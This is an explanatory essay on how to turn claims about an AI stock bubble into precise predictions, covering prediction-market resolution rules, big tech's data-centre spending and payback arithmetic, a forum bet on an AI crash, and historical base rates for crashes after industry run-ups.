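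Extending the deadline can only raise the probability of a crash. In spring 2026, traders on Manifold's X-date question gave a 4% chance of a crash by the end of June 2026, 20% by the end of that year and 41% by the end of 2027. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* recorded Polymarket's odds at 21% in early June. As the deadline approached, they fell to 12% in August and 6% on 10 October. Other news also moved them, but the odds fall as the time left for a crash shrinks, even if nothing else changes.

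RAND's draft concerns a burst before the American elections of November 2026, but its closing date is wrongly given as 4 November 2025. Its author also warned that a burst might not be clear for 6 to 12 months and then would be "clear and unmistakeable after the fact". If shares collapsed in October 2026, the forecasters might have to wait until 2027 for a verdict, and the draft doesn't specify whether a late verdict counts. If a fall takes time to confirm, the question should set one deadline for the fall and a later one for confirming it.

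### Prices, newspapers and judges

The data source and the judge hardly affect the chance that shares will crash, but they do affect the chance that a question about it resolves YES. Suppose the event has a 10% chance and a vague rule leads to the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The chance of a YES is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. Vague rules raise the chance of a YES for unlikely events and lower it for likely ones.

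Official closing prices from exchanges are a good source, but a prediction that uses them still needs a rule for share splits. When a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight but the owners lose nothing. Polymarket's rules don't cover splits, although any reasonable judge would adjust for them. The rules list several sources, from the companies and exchanges to "a consensus of credible reporting", but don't explain how to resolve conflicts between them. ClearMarket gave the question a C for clarity for that reason.

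Relying on one obscure source can be worse. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, describes a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled from maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, a map wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the question YES, and the institute later called the map change unapproved. Polymarket's clause on chip rents likewise depends on a single index, from the company Silicon Data. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reported plans for futures contracts, starting in October, based on that company's rental indices. These would give more people a reason to check the numbers, but also to influence them.

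News reports are a poor way to decide whether a bubble has burst, because journalists don't choose their words to settle bets. By September 2026 CBS News had run a headline about the AI bubble "leaking air", but AI shares then set their record on 6 October. One trader on Manifold's 2026 question bought YES partly because they expected any large fall in technology shares to get the "AI bubble" label. A trader on the before-2028 question was nervous about betting NO, fearing that a few prominent outlets would report a brief shock as the bubble finally popping.

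The press can also change how it uses a word while people are betting. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that most media organisations declined to call a suit, and Polymarket's voters decided it wasn't one. Over the following months, reporters began to use the word. The voters switched sides several times before settling on NO.

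Predictions that depend on economists' opinions are also hard to judge. The answer to Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* depends on whether there is a "general consensus among economists" that markets significantly overvalued AI companies. Its author didn't specify a survey or percentage that would establish a consensus, and a commenter wondered whether the 50% fall of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had already settled the question. Traders gave YES a 65% chance, the highest for any Manifold question here, but the wording makes it impossible to know how much of that reflects a belief about prices.

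Someone has to decide the cases that the rules don't cover. On Manifold that is normally the question's author. Kalshi, another American prediction market, leaves it to a member of staff. Polymarket puts disputes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose some of it if they vote with the losing side. That gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to, which usually but not always means voting for the truth. Astral Codex Ten concludes that most of the notorious disputes were honest cases of ambiguous rules, since "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand".

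Changing the rules after people have bet causes a different problem, as when the author of the X-date question raised the threshold to 35%. The author reasoned that only one person held a position at the time and that the stricter rule did not hurt them. A commenter thought the author should have cancelled the question and started a new one, which is safer. The table above shows how much less likely a 35% fall can be than a 20% one, so odds from before such a change cannot be compared with odds from after it. In February 2026, the author of the before-2028 question also explained what "sustained downturn" meant only after trading had started.

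### Falls with another cause

Shares rarely fall for a single reason. The Nasdaq-100 had dropped 11% from its October 2025 peak by March 2026, and Bloomberg (2026) attributed this to AI spending and the war with Iran. In July the seven large companies lost $787 billion of market value in one day, and Revell (2026), in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*, gave the same two reasons. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports several causes for the fall on 4 December. Media reports put OpenAI's revenue almost 20% below its internal target. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss a filing deadline, a day after senators questioned its chief executive about the diversion of its chips. The American economy had also unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November.

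Question writers have handled causes in several ways. The X-date question resolves without regard to cause, and its writer accepts that another shock like the American tariff announcement of April 2025 could trigger a YES. Manifold's 2026 question resolves NO for a crash with an unrelated cause, such as a war or a monetary shock, "unless media explicitly ties it to AI bubble concerns". The decision then again depends on journalists, which makes the first route to YES less clear, because a 20% fall in the seven companies otherwise needs no press verdict. Manifold's *Will an AI bubble pop cause the next depression?* relies on at least ten publications to judge the cause and stays open until the depression is over, so a forecaster may wait many years for an answer.

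A better method is to divide the value of the AI basket by the value of a broad index and measure how far that ratio falls. If an oil shock cuts the AI basket by 45% and the broad index by 35%, the ratio falls to 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.85 of its starting value, a relative fall of 15%. If the basket falls 45% while the index falls 15%, the ratio falls to 0.55 / 0.85 = 0.65 of its starting value, a relative fall of 35%. A clause requiring a relative fall of 25% would count only the second case, and nobody would have to judge from news reports what caused the fall.

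The broad index should be chosen carefully, because the largest AI companies make up a big part of ordinary American indices and pull them down when they fall. The S&P 500 Equal Weight Index reduces this effect by giving each of 500 large companies the same weight. The prediction should also require a fall in the price of AI shares themselves, not only a fall relative to the index. If AI shares stood still while the index rose 40%, the ratio would fall 29% without any crash.

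This clause can lead to two errors. It can exclude a crash that AI caused. If collapsing AI companies pulled the economy into recession, the basket might fall 50% and the index 35%, a relative fall of only 23%. It can also include a crash with another cause, because some shocks hit AI companies hardest. A blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would hurt Nvidia far more than a supermarket chain, whether or not Nvidia's shares had been overpriced.

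### A complete question

This question avoids most of these faults: "Will a basket of AI shares fall 40% by the end of 2028 and still be 25% down a year later?"

1. **Basket.** Put $100 into each of ten shares at the closing prices of 1 October 2026: Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, TSMC (New York listing), Microsoft, Alphabet (class A), Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. Never rebalance. Ignore dividends and adjust for share splits. If a buyer takes over one of the companies, its sale price stays in the basket as cash. A bankrupt company's shares count at their last traded price.
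2. **Peak.** The peak is the basket's highest closing value from 1 October 2026 up to the day in question.
3. **Fall.** On at least one trading day up to 29 December 2028, the basket closes 40% or more below its peak.
4. **Duration.** Over the twenty trading days that end one year after such a day, the basket's average close is still at least 25% below the same peak. If several days meet the third clause, one that passes this test is enough.
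5. **Source.** Only the exchanges' official closing prices count. Causes, news reports and experts' opinions do not.
6. **Judge.** A named person who owns none of the shares and has not bet settles in writing anything that the rules leave open. Nobody changes the rules after the first forecast. If they prove unworkable, the judge cancels the question.
7. **Answer.** The judge announces the result by 31 January 2030.

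Because the period starts on 1 October 2026, the peak includes the record of 6 October. Some of the fall may have happened before anyone makes a forecast, so the author should publish the basket's current distance from its peak with the question. The 25% in the fourth clause allows a partial rebound. A basket that falls from 100 to 60 can rise 25%, to 75, and the answer is still YES.

A companion question adds the clause about the whole market, which requires that the basket has also lost at least 25% relative to the S&P 500 Equal Weight Index between its peak and the day that meets the third clause. A forecaster who gives the first question 30% and the companion 20% implies a 10% chance of a lasting AI crash that comes with a slump in most other shares.

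Here are three invented price paths for the basket, each starting at 1,000. In the first, the basket peaks at 1,200 in June 2027, falls to 700 over six months and stays low, while other shares barely move. In the second, a war scare in March 2027 sends the basket from 1,090 to 690 in ten trading days and then to 640, but the basket recovers almost completely within a year. In the third, an oil shock starts a long recession and the basket loses 45% over six months, while most other shares fall too.

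| | Lasting AI crash | Panic and recovery | Long recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Low | 700 (−42%) | 640 (−42%) | 605 (−45%) |
| Broad index over the same time | −5% | −30% | −35% |
| Basket's fall relative to the index | −39% | −17% | −15% |
| Average a year later | 780 (−35%) | 1,000 (−9%) | 770 (−30%) |
| Complete question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companion question | Yes | No | No |
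| A 35% fall in ten trading days | No | Yes | No |
| A 20% fall within three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ten-day rule gives a YES only for the panic, from which the basket recovered, and the 20% rule gives a YES in every case. The complete question gives a YES for the recession, which wrongly counts in the sceptic's favour, while the companion question correctly gives a NO. But if the collapse of AI companies had caused the recession, the companion's NO would be wrong. No rule based on prices alone can separate those two recessions, so it makes sense to publish both questions.

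### What the other side has to commit to

People who say that AI is not a bubble would win by default if the only test were whether a crash came by a certain date. One way for them to take a risk is to give their own probability that the crash will come. A sceptic might say 45% and a defender 10%, and the defender would then look much worse than the sceptic if the crash came.

The other is to make a prediction of their own, because the absence of a crash doesn't show that the price was fair. A share can stop being overpriced if its price stays flat while its dividends grow. The $200 share from the first section, which was worth $115, could stay at $200 for about thirteen years until its value caught up. Its owners would have earned far less than the 8% a year they required.

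A defender could therefore write: "$1,000 put into this basket at the close on 4 December 2026, with dividends reinvested, will be worth at least as much on 31 December 2031 as $1,000 put into the S&P 500 Equal Weight Index." If prices are fair, investors should expect shares this risky to return at least as much as the market. The defender should attach a probability too, because bad luck could make the prediction fail even if the defender is right about prices, and a war could make the sceptic's prediction come true even if the sceptic is wrong about them. If AI shares stay flat for five years while others rise, both the defender and the sceptic who predicted a crash will be wrong.

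Fama doubts that anyone can recognise a bubble in advance, which is different from saying that AI shares are fairly priced. A testable prediction from his view is that people who call bubbles will forecast crashes no better than someone who gives every comparable boom the same probability of a crash. One question about AI can't test that, but a few dozen questions about different booms, with rules this precise, could.

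## Write a prediction about AI spending and revenue

Some people who call AI a bubble mean that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for. That can happen without a share-price crash. A company with a profitable main business might lose $50 billion on half-empty data centres, absorb the loss over several years and see its share price barely change. Shares can also halve while every data centre is full. For example, a company might earn 12% a year on its data centres when its lenders and shareholders require 10%. The data centres are worth building, but if investors bought the shares expecting a 25% return on them, the price will drop sharply when they learn the actual return.

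### What companies spend and earn

In October 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon expected their capital spending for that year to total about $380 billion, according to *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025). For 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is up to about $740 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. The total has hardly changed since July, when *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put it at $745 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

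The companies have also signed contracts for later years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of it. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, so you can't work out yearly spending from the total. The total also includes some unrelated items, such as content licences, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

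Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and among Quiroz-Gutierrez's five companies only Microsoft's was still positive. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028. Negative free cash flow doesn't prove that the spending is a mistake, because any company that builds before it sells can have it. But the companies now rely more on lenders and investors, who could change their minds quickly.

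AI developers' revenue is harder to find, because many are private and large companies often combine AI sales with other sales in their reports. Anthropic became an exception when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it published its first prospectus on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 2 November, added third-quarter results, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue was $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

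Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing bought at short notice, but also to $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, an amount equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

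### The payback condition

Data centres pay for themselves if the revenue they bring in covers three costs: replacing the assets when they wear out or become obsolete, running them, and paying the people who supplied the money. As a formula:

$$R \ge \frac{K}{L} + rK + C$$

Here *R* is yearly revenue, *K* is the capital spending, *L* is the assets' useful life in years, *r* is the cost of capital, and *C* is yearly running costs, such as electricity, staff and research.

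The four largest spenders plan to spend $740 billion in 2026. If what they build lasts five years and the cost of capital is 10%, replacement costs $148 billion a year and the return to lenders and shareholders another $74 billion. Customers would therefore have to pay $222 billion a year, on top of running costs, to justify one year's building.

Two of these inputs are very uncertain. Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful, and some of the $740 billion pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The table shows the revenue needed each year, before running costs, at a 10% cost of capital.

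| Useful life | All $740 billion is for AI | 75% is for AI | 50% is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $444 billion | $333 billion | $222 billion |
| 3 years | $321 billion | $241 billion | $160 billion |
| 5 years | $222 billion | $167 billion | $111 billion |
| 8 years | $167 billion | $125 billion | $83 billion |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, so two analysts can look at the same spending and reach opposite conclusions. Applying a single useful life to the whole data centre is also crude, because buildings outlast chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. The requirement is about $200 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and the buildings twenty, but $279 billion if the equipment lasts only three.

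The formula is slightly too strict because it always applies 10% interest to the full sum, even though the owners get some of it back each year. Equal yearly payments that repay $740 billion over five years at 10% interest would be $195 billion each.

Running costs raise the requirement again. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and about $5 billion, or 43% of its revenue, on everything else. If that 43% applied to all AI revenue, only 57 cents of each dollar would be left to pay for data centres, and the $222 billion would become about $390 billion. One company's quarter is a weak basis for an industry estimate, but it shows running costs are too large to ignore.

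Each year of building also adds to the annual cost. If spending was $380 billion in 2025 and reaches $740 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the assets from those three years will together need $636 billion a year before running costs.

Checking the condition against revenue is difficult, because adding up companies' reported revenue counts some money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 of it for computing, the two companies report $150 of revenue, but the customer paid only $100. Some benefits of AI also never appear as AI revenue. Meta has no cloud business, but it credits AI with better-targeted advertising, and its revenue grew 28% in the second quarter, according to 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results.

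### The case that companies are overbuilding

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, made the case in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, arguing mainly that revenue can't grow fast enough. He cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that data centres built from 2026 to 2030 will cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. To earn 10% on that investment, the bank estimates, the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year forever. Storm also cites the consultancy Bain, which estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and expected it to fall $800 billion short.

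Storm treats these estimates as agreeing, but one is three times the other. The bank's $650 billion is 13% of $5 trillion. After a 10% return, 3% a year is left to replace the assets. That is enough only if they last more than thirty years or if the bank counted only part of the spending. If the assets last five years, $5 trillion of them would need $1.5 trillion a year to cover replacement and the same return, before running costs.

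He makes a more serious mistake in his evidence on demand. He writes that only 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, which he says is about 4 million people, but 5% of 800 million is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, far more than the roughly $3 billion he thinks OpenAI earns from ChatGPT's paying users.

He also argues that the cost of running AI models is rising faster than revenue, based on estimates that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion running its models over seven quarters while earning at least $6.8 billion. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against this as a general rule, because its revenue rose from 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 to just over $2 in the second quarter of 2026.

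Storm expected that models would stop improving much and that customers would never trust them with important work. Since then, AI agents have made large gains on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which weakens that argument. He also thinks shortages of workers, electrical equipment and grid connections will make it impossible to build the planned data centres in time. If so, companies may waste money on delays, but they are less likely to end up with too many data centres.

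His warning about debt is stronger. If companies borrow to buy chips that become obsolete within two or three years, the debt can outlast the chips. Anthropic faces a similar mismatch. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in its October filing, 70% of which it can't cancel. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Storm also predicted that competition would force prices down, and Anthropic has reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

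### Circular financing

In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which pledged to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect it has swapped chips for a stake in the developer. That may be a good trade, but the sales are not evidence of demand. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

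Anthropic has similar arrangements. Its May 2026 funding round raised $65 billion, of which $15 billion came from large cloud companies. Anthropic announced that this included $5 billion from Amazon, with which it had just agreed to use up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Still, its second-quarter revenue was about twice its computing bill, so customers' payments could have covered that bill. The customer base was broad, with 11,900 businesses each bringing in more than $100,000 a year. But Anthropic will need far more revenue to meet its commitments for later years.

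It can be hard to find out who bears the risk. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The details are scattered across four other companies' filings. Some commitments are also less binding than they look. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

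### Evidence that customers will pay

Defenders of the spending reply that demand exceeds supply. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026. According to 金融界, growth also sped up at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and Meta received many offers to rent its computing power. The high price Anthropic paid for computing at short notice is also good evidence of a shortage, since buyers rarely pay a premium for something in surplus. But a shortage in 2026 doesn't guarantee customers in 2029, and railway and fibre-optic companies overbuilt in earlier booms even though demand was growing. The cloud companies' returns also depend partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money to honour their contracts.

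Defenders also point to profits that companies have already made. By Storm's own figures, AI-related companies produced nearly 80% of the growth in the S&P 500's earnings between November 2022 and October 2025. Those profits are real, but Nvidia's chip sales are largely other companies' capital spending. The sales show that companies are building, but not whether customers will pay for the result.

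The balance sheets are strong as well. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year and generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Companies this rich can survive a costly mistake, so a quick wave of bankruptcies is unlikely. They can also afford to keep building long after demand falls short of their expectations.

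### A bet on an AI crash

In spring 2025 Remmelt, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. He described these as odds of 1 to 7, which imply a 12.5% chance, but the stakes were 1 to 8, so he would break even at 11%. He loosely guessed that the chance of a crash that year was 40%, although he expected to lower this once he had precise criteria. When someone asked why he offered such poor odds, he answered that he wanted to profit.

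He admitted that he found a crash hard to define. Among his suggestions were a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% slump in subscriptions, data-centre owners unable to cover their debts, and a majority vote by forum members. Another member, Marcus, thought he was wrong and agreed to bet. While negotiating the terms, they considered several measures and dropped them:

- **AI's share of venture-capital deals falling below 30%.** A huge investment in a company such as SpaceX or Stripe could have lowered the share without any trouble in AI. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, which would have made the measure even harder to apply.
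- **Anthropic's valuation falling below $30 billion.** Remmelt wanted a higher threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on 19 November 2026.
- **The share of AI companies in Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups.** Marcus thought its staff would notice a downturn early. Remmelt thought they would be the last to give up on AI, and they were already choosing companies for summer 2025.
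- **The amount that OpenAI or Anthropic raised in its next funding round.** Marcus pointed out that a small top-up could trigger this by accident.

Marcus also wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or a general market fall could cause. They compromised on criteria that required AI companies' revenue to fall by at least half. A reader then pointed out that this contradicted Remmelt's view that a crash would most likely hit investment, while subscription revenue could mostly hold up. In that case he would be right about the crash and still lose the bet. Remmelt conceded that the revenue test captured his view only indirectly, and accepted this as part of getting the high odds he had asked for.

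The revenue figures strongly contradict Remmelt's prediction. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI has reportedly missed an internal revenue target, but that is much less serious than revenue falling by half. His wider forecast, that a crash is likely by 2029, is still open.

He had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep losing more than $5 billion a year each until investors gave up on them. Anthropic instead had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. He could still have won a bet on reported losses by accident, because Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months. Nearly all of that loss came from notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

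### Three predictions that public filings can settle

Someone who thinks that companies are overbuilding could make these predictions.

One prediction about revenue is "Anthropic will report revenue of less than $100 billion for 2027." Its annual report, due in early 2028, will settle this. The company has to publish one because its shares now trade on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its commitments would cost about $90 billion a year if they fell evenly over ten years, so revenue of $100 billion would leave little for anything else. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $68 billion in 2027. Growth of 10% a quarter would bring it to about $95 billion, and growth of 20% to $131 billion. The weakness of this prediction is that it could come true because Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, even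 if the industry as a whole did well.

**Spending cuts.** "In two consecutive quarters ending by 31 December 2028, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together report capital spending at least 20% lower than a year earlier." Their quarterly reports will show whether it came true. The total should include assets they obtain through new leases, so that a switch from buying to renting doesn't look like a cut. This prediction would detect the collapse in investment that Remmelt feared his revenue test would miss. It could also come true for harmless reasons, such as a steep fall in chip prices.

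**Write-downs.** "For the quarters that end in 2027 and 2028, the same four companies will together report write-downs of at least $37 billion on data centres, chips and related leases." A company writes down an asset when it is worth less than the company's books state. The $37 billion threshold is 5% of the planned spending for 2026. Notes in the companies' quarterly and annual reports will show whether the prediction was correct.

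Under American accounting rules, write-downs are a slow signal of overbuilding. A company normally has to write down a data centre only if the total cash it expects the centre to generate, without discounting, is less than the centre's book value. If a data centre costs $10 billion and brings in $11 billion over five years after running costs, the company can avoid a write-down, even though the owners needed about $13 billion to earn 10% a year. A company can also shorten the assumed useful life of its chips. On $740 billion of assets, a cut from five years to three would raise yearly depreciation from $148 billion to $247 billion without any write-down. Large write-downs would therefore be strong evidence of overbuilding, but their absence would be only weak evidence that the spending had paid off.

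## Find a base rate in past stock-price run-ups

To estimate the probability of a crash in AI shares, a forecaster can start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome followed in comparable past cases. The choice of those cases, called the reference class, matters far more than the arithmetic. The share of past booms that ended in a crash ranges from about 5% to 80%, depending on what rose, how far it rose and how the researcher defined a crash.

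### The 40 run-ups

To test Fama's claim that price declines are not predictable, Greenwood and colleagues took the monthly returns of American shares from 1926 to 2014, sorted them into 48 industries such as coal, chemicals and computer software, and looked for industries that met three conditions:

- The industry returned at least 100% over two years.
- Over the same two years it beat the whole stock market by at least 100 percentage points.
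- It returned at least 50% over five years.

The second condition removes industries that merely rose with everything else. If the market gained 40%, an industry had to gain 140%. The five-year condition removes recoveries, since an industry that halves and then gains 150% is only 25% above its old price. The published article gives the five-year threshold as 50% in its text but 100% in the captions of its two run-up tables. The 50% figure is almost certainly right, because two later studies that copied the method use it.

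Greenwood and colleagues flagged an industry in the first month it met all the conditions, then ignored it for two years to avoid counting the same boom repeatedly. They found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, and 21 of them (53%) ended in a crash. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any later peak within two years of the flag. The chance of a crash for an industry picked at random in any two-year period was 14%.

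Any threshold between 32% and 44% would give the same 21 crashes as the 40% threshold, because the worst fall among the 19 survivors was 32% and the mildest crash was 44%. A threshold of 50% gives 18 crashes, and a threshold of 20% gives 31. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Crashes followed larger run-ups more often. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with lower and higher thresholds, and then with 107 run-ups in 31 other countries.

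| Rise over two years, outright and relative to the market | American run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

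The rows overlap because an industry that rises 150% first passes 50%. The foreign figures support the American ones less than they seem to, because 24% of foreign industries crashed in any two-year period. Half of the foreign run-ups were followed by a crash, so a run-up roughly doubled the risk there, compared with almost quadrupling it in the United States.

### Why the average return is zero

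Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the year after the flag. Over two years they gained nothing, and neither did the market. By then the 21 that crashed were down 42% on average and the 19 survivors were up 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. An investor who knew only that an industry had doubled could not have expected to lose money in it, but could have known that a crash was much more likely than usual.

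Even a correct crash forecast could look wrong for a long time. In the 21 crashes, prices rose another 30% on average after the industry met the conditions, before peaking about six months later. Computer software met the conditions in March 1999, rose a further 59% in eleven months and then fell 60%. A crash forecast made that March came true within the two years, but it looked wrong for nearly a year. The fall began within three months in nine cases, while computer hardware kept rising for seventeen months.

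A crash measured from the peak does not always leave investors who bought at the flag with a loss. Precious-metal shares more than doubled after their flag in December 1979 and then lost 48%, but two years after the flag they were still up 9%. In each of the other 20 crashes, the industry's price was lower two years after the flag than at the flag.

Fama's claim about averages looks weaker for the largest run-ups. Industries that had risen by 150% or more trailed the market by an average of 10 percentage points over the next two years. But there were only 15 of them, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

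Volatility could also explain the crash rate, because industries that double are volatile, and volatile prices are more likely to fall by 40% even without a bubble. The random-price model used earlier for an AI basket gives a 14% chance of a 40% fall within two years if yearly volatility is 20%, and 46% if it is 30%. Those figures are close to the crash rates of 14% for any industry and 53% after a run-up. But when Greenwood and colleagues compared industries with the same past volatility, those that had doubled still crashed much more often.

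*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) put more weight on volatility. It repeated the industry test with data up to 2024, which gave 48 run-ups, and with separate records from 1871 to 1938, which gave 52. In both sets the average price went flat after the run-up, as in the original study. After an industry doubled within one year, both a crash and another boom became much more likely. Greenwood and colleagues did not find the same increase in booms. In their data, 18% of the industries that doubled earned at least 40% more than safe government bills over the next two years, a slightly smaller share than among industries that had risen by 50%.

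The studies define booms differently, so both findings can be true. The disagreement matters for deciding whether a run-up is a bubble. A run-up that raises the odds of both a crash and another boom is a sign of risk but only weak evidence of overpricing. The evidence is stronger if it raises only the odds of a crash. A forecaster estimating the probability of a 40% fall would give the same number in either case.

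### Warning signs

Greenwood and colleagues also tested whether eleven features visible when an industry was flagged separated the industries that crashed from those that didn't. Historians of bubbles had already described most of these features.

| Feature at the time of the flag | Industries that crashed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year (0 to 100, against all shares) | up 9 | down 3 |
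| Companies that went public or issued at least 5% new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Gain during the second year of the run-up, in percent of the starting price | 123 | 91 |
| Lead of younger companies' shares over older ones', in percentage points | 5 | −2 |
| Price of the whole American market relative to ten years of earnings | 25 | 19 |
| Share-trading rank (0 to 100, against all shares) | 67 | 70 |

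The third row shows what they call acceleration, meaning that more of the rise came recently. Part of the gap between the industries that crashed and those that didn't arises because the ones that crashed had risen further in total (172% against 141%). Even so, about 71% of their gain came in the second year, compared with 64% for those that didn't crash.

Heavy trading, which many accounts of the dot-com years treat as the mark of a bubble, did not help tell the industries that crashed from those that didn't, because trading was far above normal in both groups. Sales growth did not help either, since nearly every industry whose stock price doubles has fast-growing sales. Defenders of AI often answer talk of a bubble by pointing to revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, which is a good reason to think the company's value has risen.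 But it is weak evidence against a crash, because the industries that crashed had growing sales too.

Testing eleven features can make some look meaningful by luck. If none were connected with crashes and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹), assuming the tests were independent. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each feature in proportion to the number tested. With this correction, only acceleration passed in the American data, and only at the looser 10% level. A milder method limits the expected share of flukes among the accepted features to about a tenth. Six features passed it: acceleration, rising volatility, younger companies outperforming, share issuance, a high market-wide price relative to earnings, and a high price relative to the companies' book value.

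In the foreign data, the same method selected eight features. The level of volatility became the strongest sign, although it had not mattered at all in America, and issuance became a weaker one. Abroad, industries of young companies crashed more often, but in America the industries that crashed had older companies on average, the reverse of what Greenwood and colleagues had expected. With only 40 cases, a forecaster should treat these features as reasons to adjust a forecast slightly, not as inputs to a formula.

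Arif and Sul (2023), in *Does Accounting Information Identify Bubbles for Fama?*, tried a twelfth feature that suits the AI boom better than any of these. They measured how fast companies were adding to their net operating assets, which are factories, equipment, inventory and everything else tied up in running the business, less what they owe suppliers. Using the same rules for run-ups and crashes, they found 240 run-ups in 49 countries between 1992 and 2020, of which 114, or 48%, crashed. In the United States, 10 of 18 crashed. Industries investing more heavily crashed more often. The tenth of run-ups with the least investment returned 16% on average over the next two years, while the tenth with the most lost about 4%.

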